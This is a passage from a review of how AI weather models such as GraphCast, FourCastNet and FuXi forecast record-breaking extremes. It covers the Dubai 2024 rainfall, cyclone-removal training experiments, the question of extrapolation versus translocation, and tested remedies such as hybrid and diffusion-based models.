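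In several record events, AI models forecast the place and time well but not the strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the U.S. High Plains and lowered temperatures by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models forecast the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But they did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across it. Schumacher and colleagues (2025), who studied the event, suspect that the AI models gave the front a speed typical of past fronts, which happened to be closer to its actual speed.

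The review describes a similar split for the rain that broke China's hourly record in Henan in July 2021. GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES did, and it also predicted the timing better in forecasts that began a few days before the rain. HRES was better at predicting the total amount, which GraphCast underestimated even in forecasts that began when the rain started.

The benchmark's 98 tropical cyclones are a broader sample, though not all of them broke records. AI models predicted wind speed at landfall less accurately than HRES throughout the Eastern Hemisphere. In the Western Hemisphere, they mostly predicted the storms' central pressure more accurately than HRES.

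### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

A more direct test of extrapolation is to remove one kind of weather from the training data and see how well the model forecasts it. Scher and Messori took this approach in 2019 with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. Their neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but performed very poorly on any part left out of the training data.

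Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did the same with a full weather model, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above (on a wind-speed scale of 1 to 5) from the training data and tested the model on Category 5 storms. The model could not forecast them accurately, even though its training data still contained weaker cyclones.

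Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong cyclones from one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions could still forecast strong storms in that basin, but less well than the version trained on the complete data.

This experiment is better evidence about extrapolation than any comparison with HRES, because the researchers changed only the training data. The result does not depend on how good HRES is or on whether the reference dataset favors one model.

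The cyclone study has two limits as evidence about the April study. First, it used FourCastNet, an early AI model, and nobody in these studies repeated the full experiment with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi. In a 2024 preprint, the researchers wrote that they expected the finding to apply to other models because these learn in similar ways. Second, the gap in the training data was very wide. A Category 5 storm has winds at least 40% stronger than the top of Category 2, whereas a heat record may beat the old one by a fraction of a degree.

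### Dubai's rain in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier of ECMWF report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth. One station in the UAE measured 259.5 mm in 24 hours.

In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined how GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi forecast the storm. They used ERA5 as the truth because the models had trained on its rainfall. The table gives the peak rainfall over 12 hours, averaged over a 100 by 100 km area around the city.

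| Source | Peak 12-hour rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|
| ERA5, highest value in 1979–2021 | 33 |
| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 |
| GraphCast, five days ahead | over 50 |
| AIFS, five days ahead | over 50 |
| GraphCast, eight days ahead | over 40 |
| FuXi, five days ahead | about 25 |
| FuXi, one day ahead | 44 |

GraphCast and AIFS forecast far more rain than the local maximum in their training data. Their five-day forecasts underestimated the storm's total rain by only about 10% and 15%, respectively. The case therefore shows that an AI model can forecast rain without local precedent. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, but the study did not compare it with the AI models, so the case is not evidence that AI models forecast such rain better.

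Sun and colleagues consider two ways a model could forecast a storm near Dubai that is stronger than any it has seen there. It could extrapolate from weaker storms in the area, or it could apply what it learned from equally strong storms in other regions, which they call translocation.

The training data contained many examples a model could use for translocation. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, the ordinary low-pressure storm of the middle latitudes. Many such storms between 20°N and 50°N had brought as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

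Around Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity about 1.5 km above the ground were both high but within their past local ranges. Together, though, they carried more moisture northward than in any earlier case there. A test that looks at one variable at a time, as the April study's does, would not have flagged either.

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers altered GraphCast's training data. They capped rainfall in the similar storms outside the Dubai area at 15 mm per six hours, or 30 mm per 12 hours, close to Dubai's old maximum. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the altered 2008–2017 data. If the model had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, the change should have made little difference.

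The new forecast for Dubai reached only slightly more than 30 mm of rain. The model still forecast the wind and pressure patterns correctly, and its average global accuracy hardly changed. Its rainfall forecasts for the tropics, where the researchers had not changed the data, also changed little. Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast's original forecast relied on what the model had learned from storms in other regions.

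The experiment shows that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The researchers kept the strong storms in the training data with false rainfall, whereas the cyclone study removed its strong storms. GraphCast therefore learned from the altered data that even a very moist storm brings no more than 30 mm, so a well-trained model should forecast close to 30 mm. Retraining GraphCast from the start without those storms would be a cleaner test, but the researchers judged it too expensive.

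The study compared the altered model with the original GraphCast, which had trained over three-day forecasts. The altered model's further training used one-day forecasts. Giving a second copy of GraphCast the same further training on unaltered data would have shown whether this difference affected the results. The stable results in the tropics suggest that it had little effect.

The published version appeared in Science Advances in October 2026. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth titled its announcement *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. That claim is broad for a study of one storm, especially since FuXi's five-day forecast missed most of the rain.

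GraphCast also did badly on stronger storms. Sun and colleagues examined the five extratropical cyclones with the heaviest rain in 2020–2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. All five storms were within the global range of its training data.

Some of this shortfall comes from choosing the storms by their observed rainfall. The researchers also attribute it to the rarity of very heavy rain in the training data and to neural networks learning broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Training over many forecast steps makes the loss of detail worse, because the network reduces its error by smoothing out small features that it cannot place correctly days ahead. FuXi was trained over more forecast steps than GraphCast, and its forecasts lost more detail as the lead time grew.

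### When a local record is familiar weather

Weather that sets a record in one grid cell can still resemble weather elsewhere in a model's global training data. GraphCast uses the same learned parameters everywhere, so training on weather in one region can improve its forecasts in another.

The two experiments suggest that any limit on an AI model's forecasts depends on the strongest similar weather anywhere in its training data. FourCastNet failed on Category 5 cyclones when its training data had no strong cyclones from any basin. When strong cyclones were missing from only one basin, it could still forecast them there. If the limit depended on each location's own past weather, FourCastNet would have failed in that basin too.

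This is evidence against a soft cap on forecasts at the local record. Zhang and colleagues interpret the growing errors in their study as a sign of such a cap, but averaging, the other explanation, also makes errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken.

FuXi's forecasts for Dubai show how smoothing can look like a cap set by the training data. Five days ahead, FuXi forecast a peak of about 25 mm, below the old local maximum of 33 mm. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm. A cap should have held at both lead times, whereas smoothing increases with lead time.

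However, smoothing does not easily explain the large errors in 12-hour forecasts of cold records in 2018. Some of those records may have had no close counterpart in the training data.

Sun and colleagues argue that a model can apply what it learned from one event to another only if the two have similar dynamics, meaning similar patterns of wind, pressure, heat and moisture. Training on 45°C afternoons in the Sahara may therefore be little help in forecasting 45°C in a Canadian valley. Messori and colleagues report that Zhu and Dai (2026) found something consistent with this in a version of FuXi for longer forecasts. It forecast cold spells in Europe and Asia three to four weeks ahead, but did worse when the wind pattern was unusual and the training data had few similar cases.

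Researchers could run a better test by sorting the April study's records according to whether the training data contain similar weather, at least as strong, in another region. Zhang and colleagues did not sort them this way. If extrapolation is the problem, the AI models' errors should be largest on the records with no such counterpart. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend that studies of extrapolation focus on events at or beyond the edge of the global range.

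### Remedies that researchers have tested

Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes to the training data, since a climate model can produce storms and heatwaves stronger than any on record. They cite FourCastNet, which forecast strong cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Those storms came from ERA5, so the experiment shows that examples of strong storms help but doesn't test whether simulated ones would work as well. In November 2026, Messori and colleagues described both training on simulations of a warmer climate and adding physical constraints as largely untested for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues also suggest methods from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, but report no test of them.

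There is more evidence for methods that restore the detail lost to smoothing. FuXi-Extreme (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, the same kind of network as GenCast, to sharpen FuXi's forecasts near the ground. It beat both FuXi and HRES at forecasting extreme rain, wind and temperature worldwide, but HRES still forecast the strength of tropical cyclones better. Finer grids also help. In a 2025 study by Baño-Medina and colleagues, a regional AI model with a 6 km grid forecast extreme rain from atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) better than both ECMWF's physics-based model and the 31 km global AI model it was based on.

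Hybrid models have been tested the most, though mainly on extremes within the range of past weather. Su and colleagues (2026) used FuXi to steer the large-scale winds in China's global physics-based model. The combination kept the physics-based model's skill at forecasting the intensity of rain and cyclones, and gained FuXi's skill at forecasting cyclone tracks and where rain falls.

A regional physics-based model can also take the weather at its borders from an AI forecast. Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this for the floods in northern China in July 2023. The regional model gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when it took its border weather from Pangu-Weather, compared with up to 3 days when it used GFS. This is a large gain, but it comes from a single case.

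Other hybrids use machine learning to correct a finished forecast. Jahan and colleagues (2025) reduced the RMSE of wind gust forecasts for storms in the northeastern United States by 47% compared with the uncorrected regional model. Guan and colleagues (2026) corrected forecasts made several weeks ahead by both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS, and improved most of them, including forecasts of extremes. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time forecasting competition, their system came first for every variable and lead time, ahead of six operational centres and AIFS.
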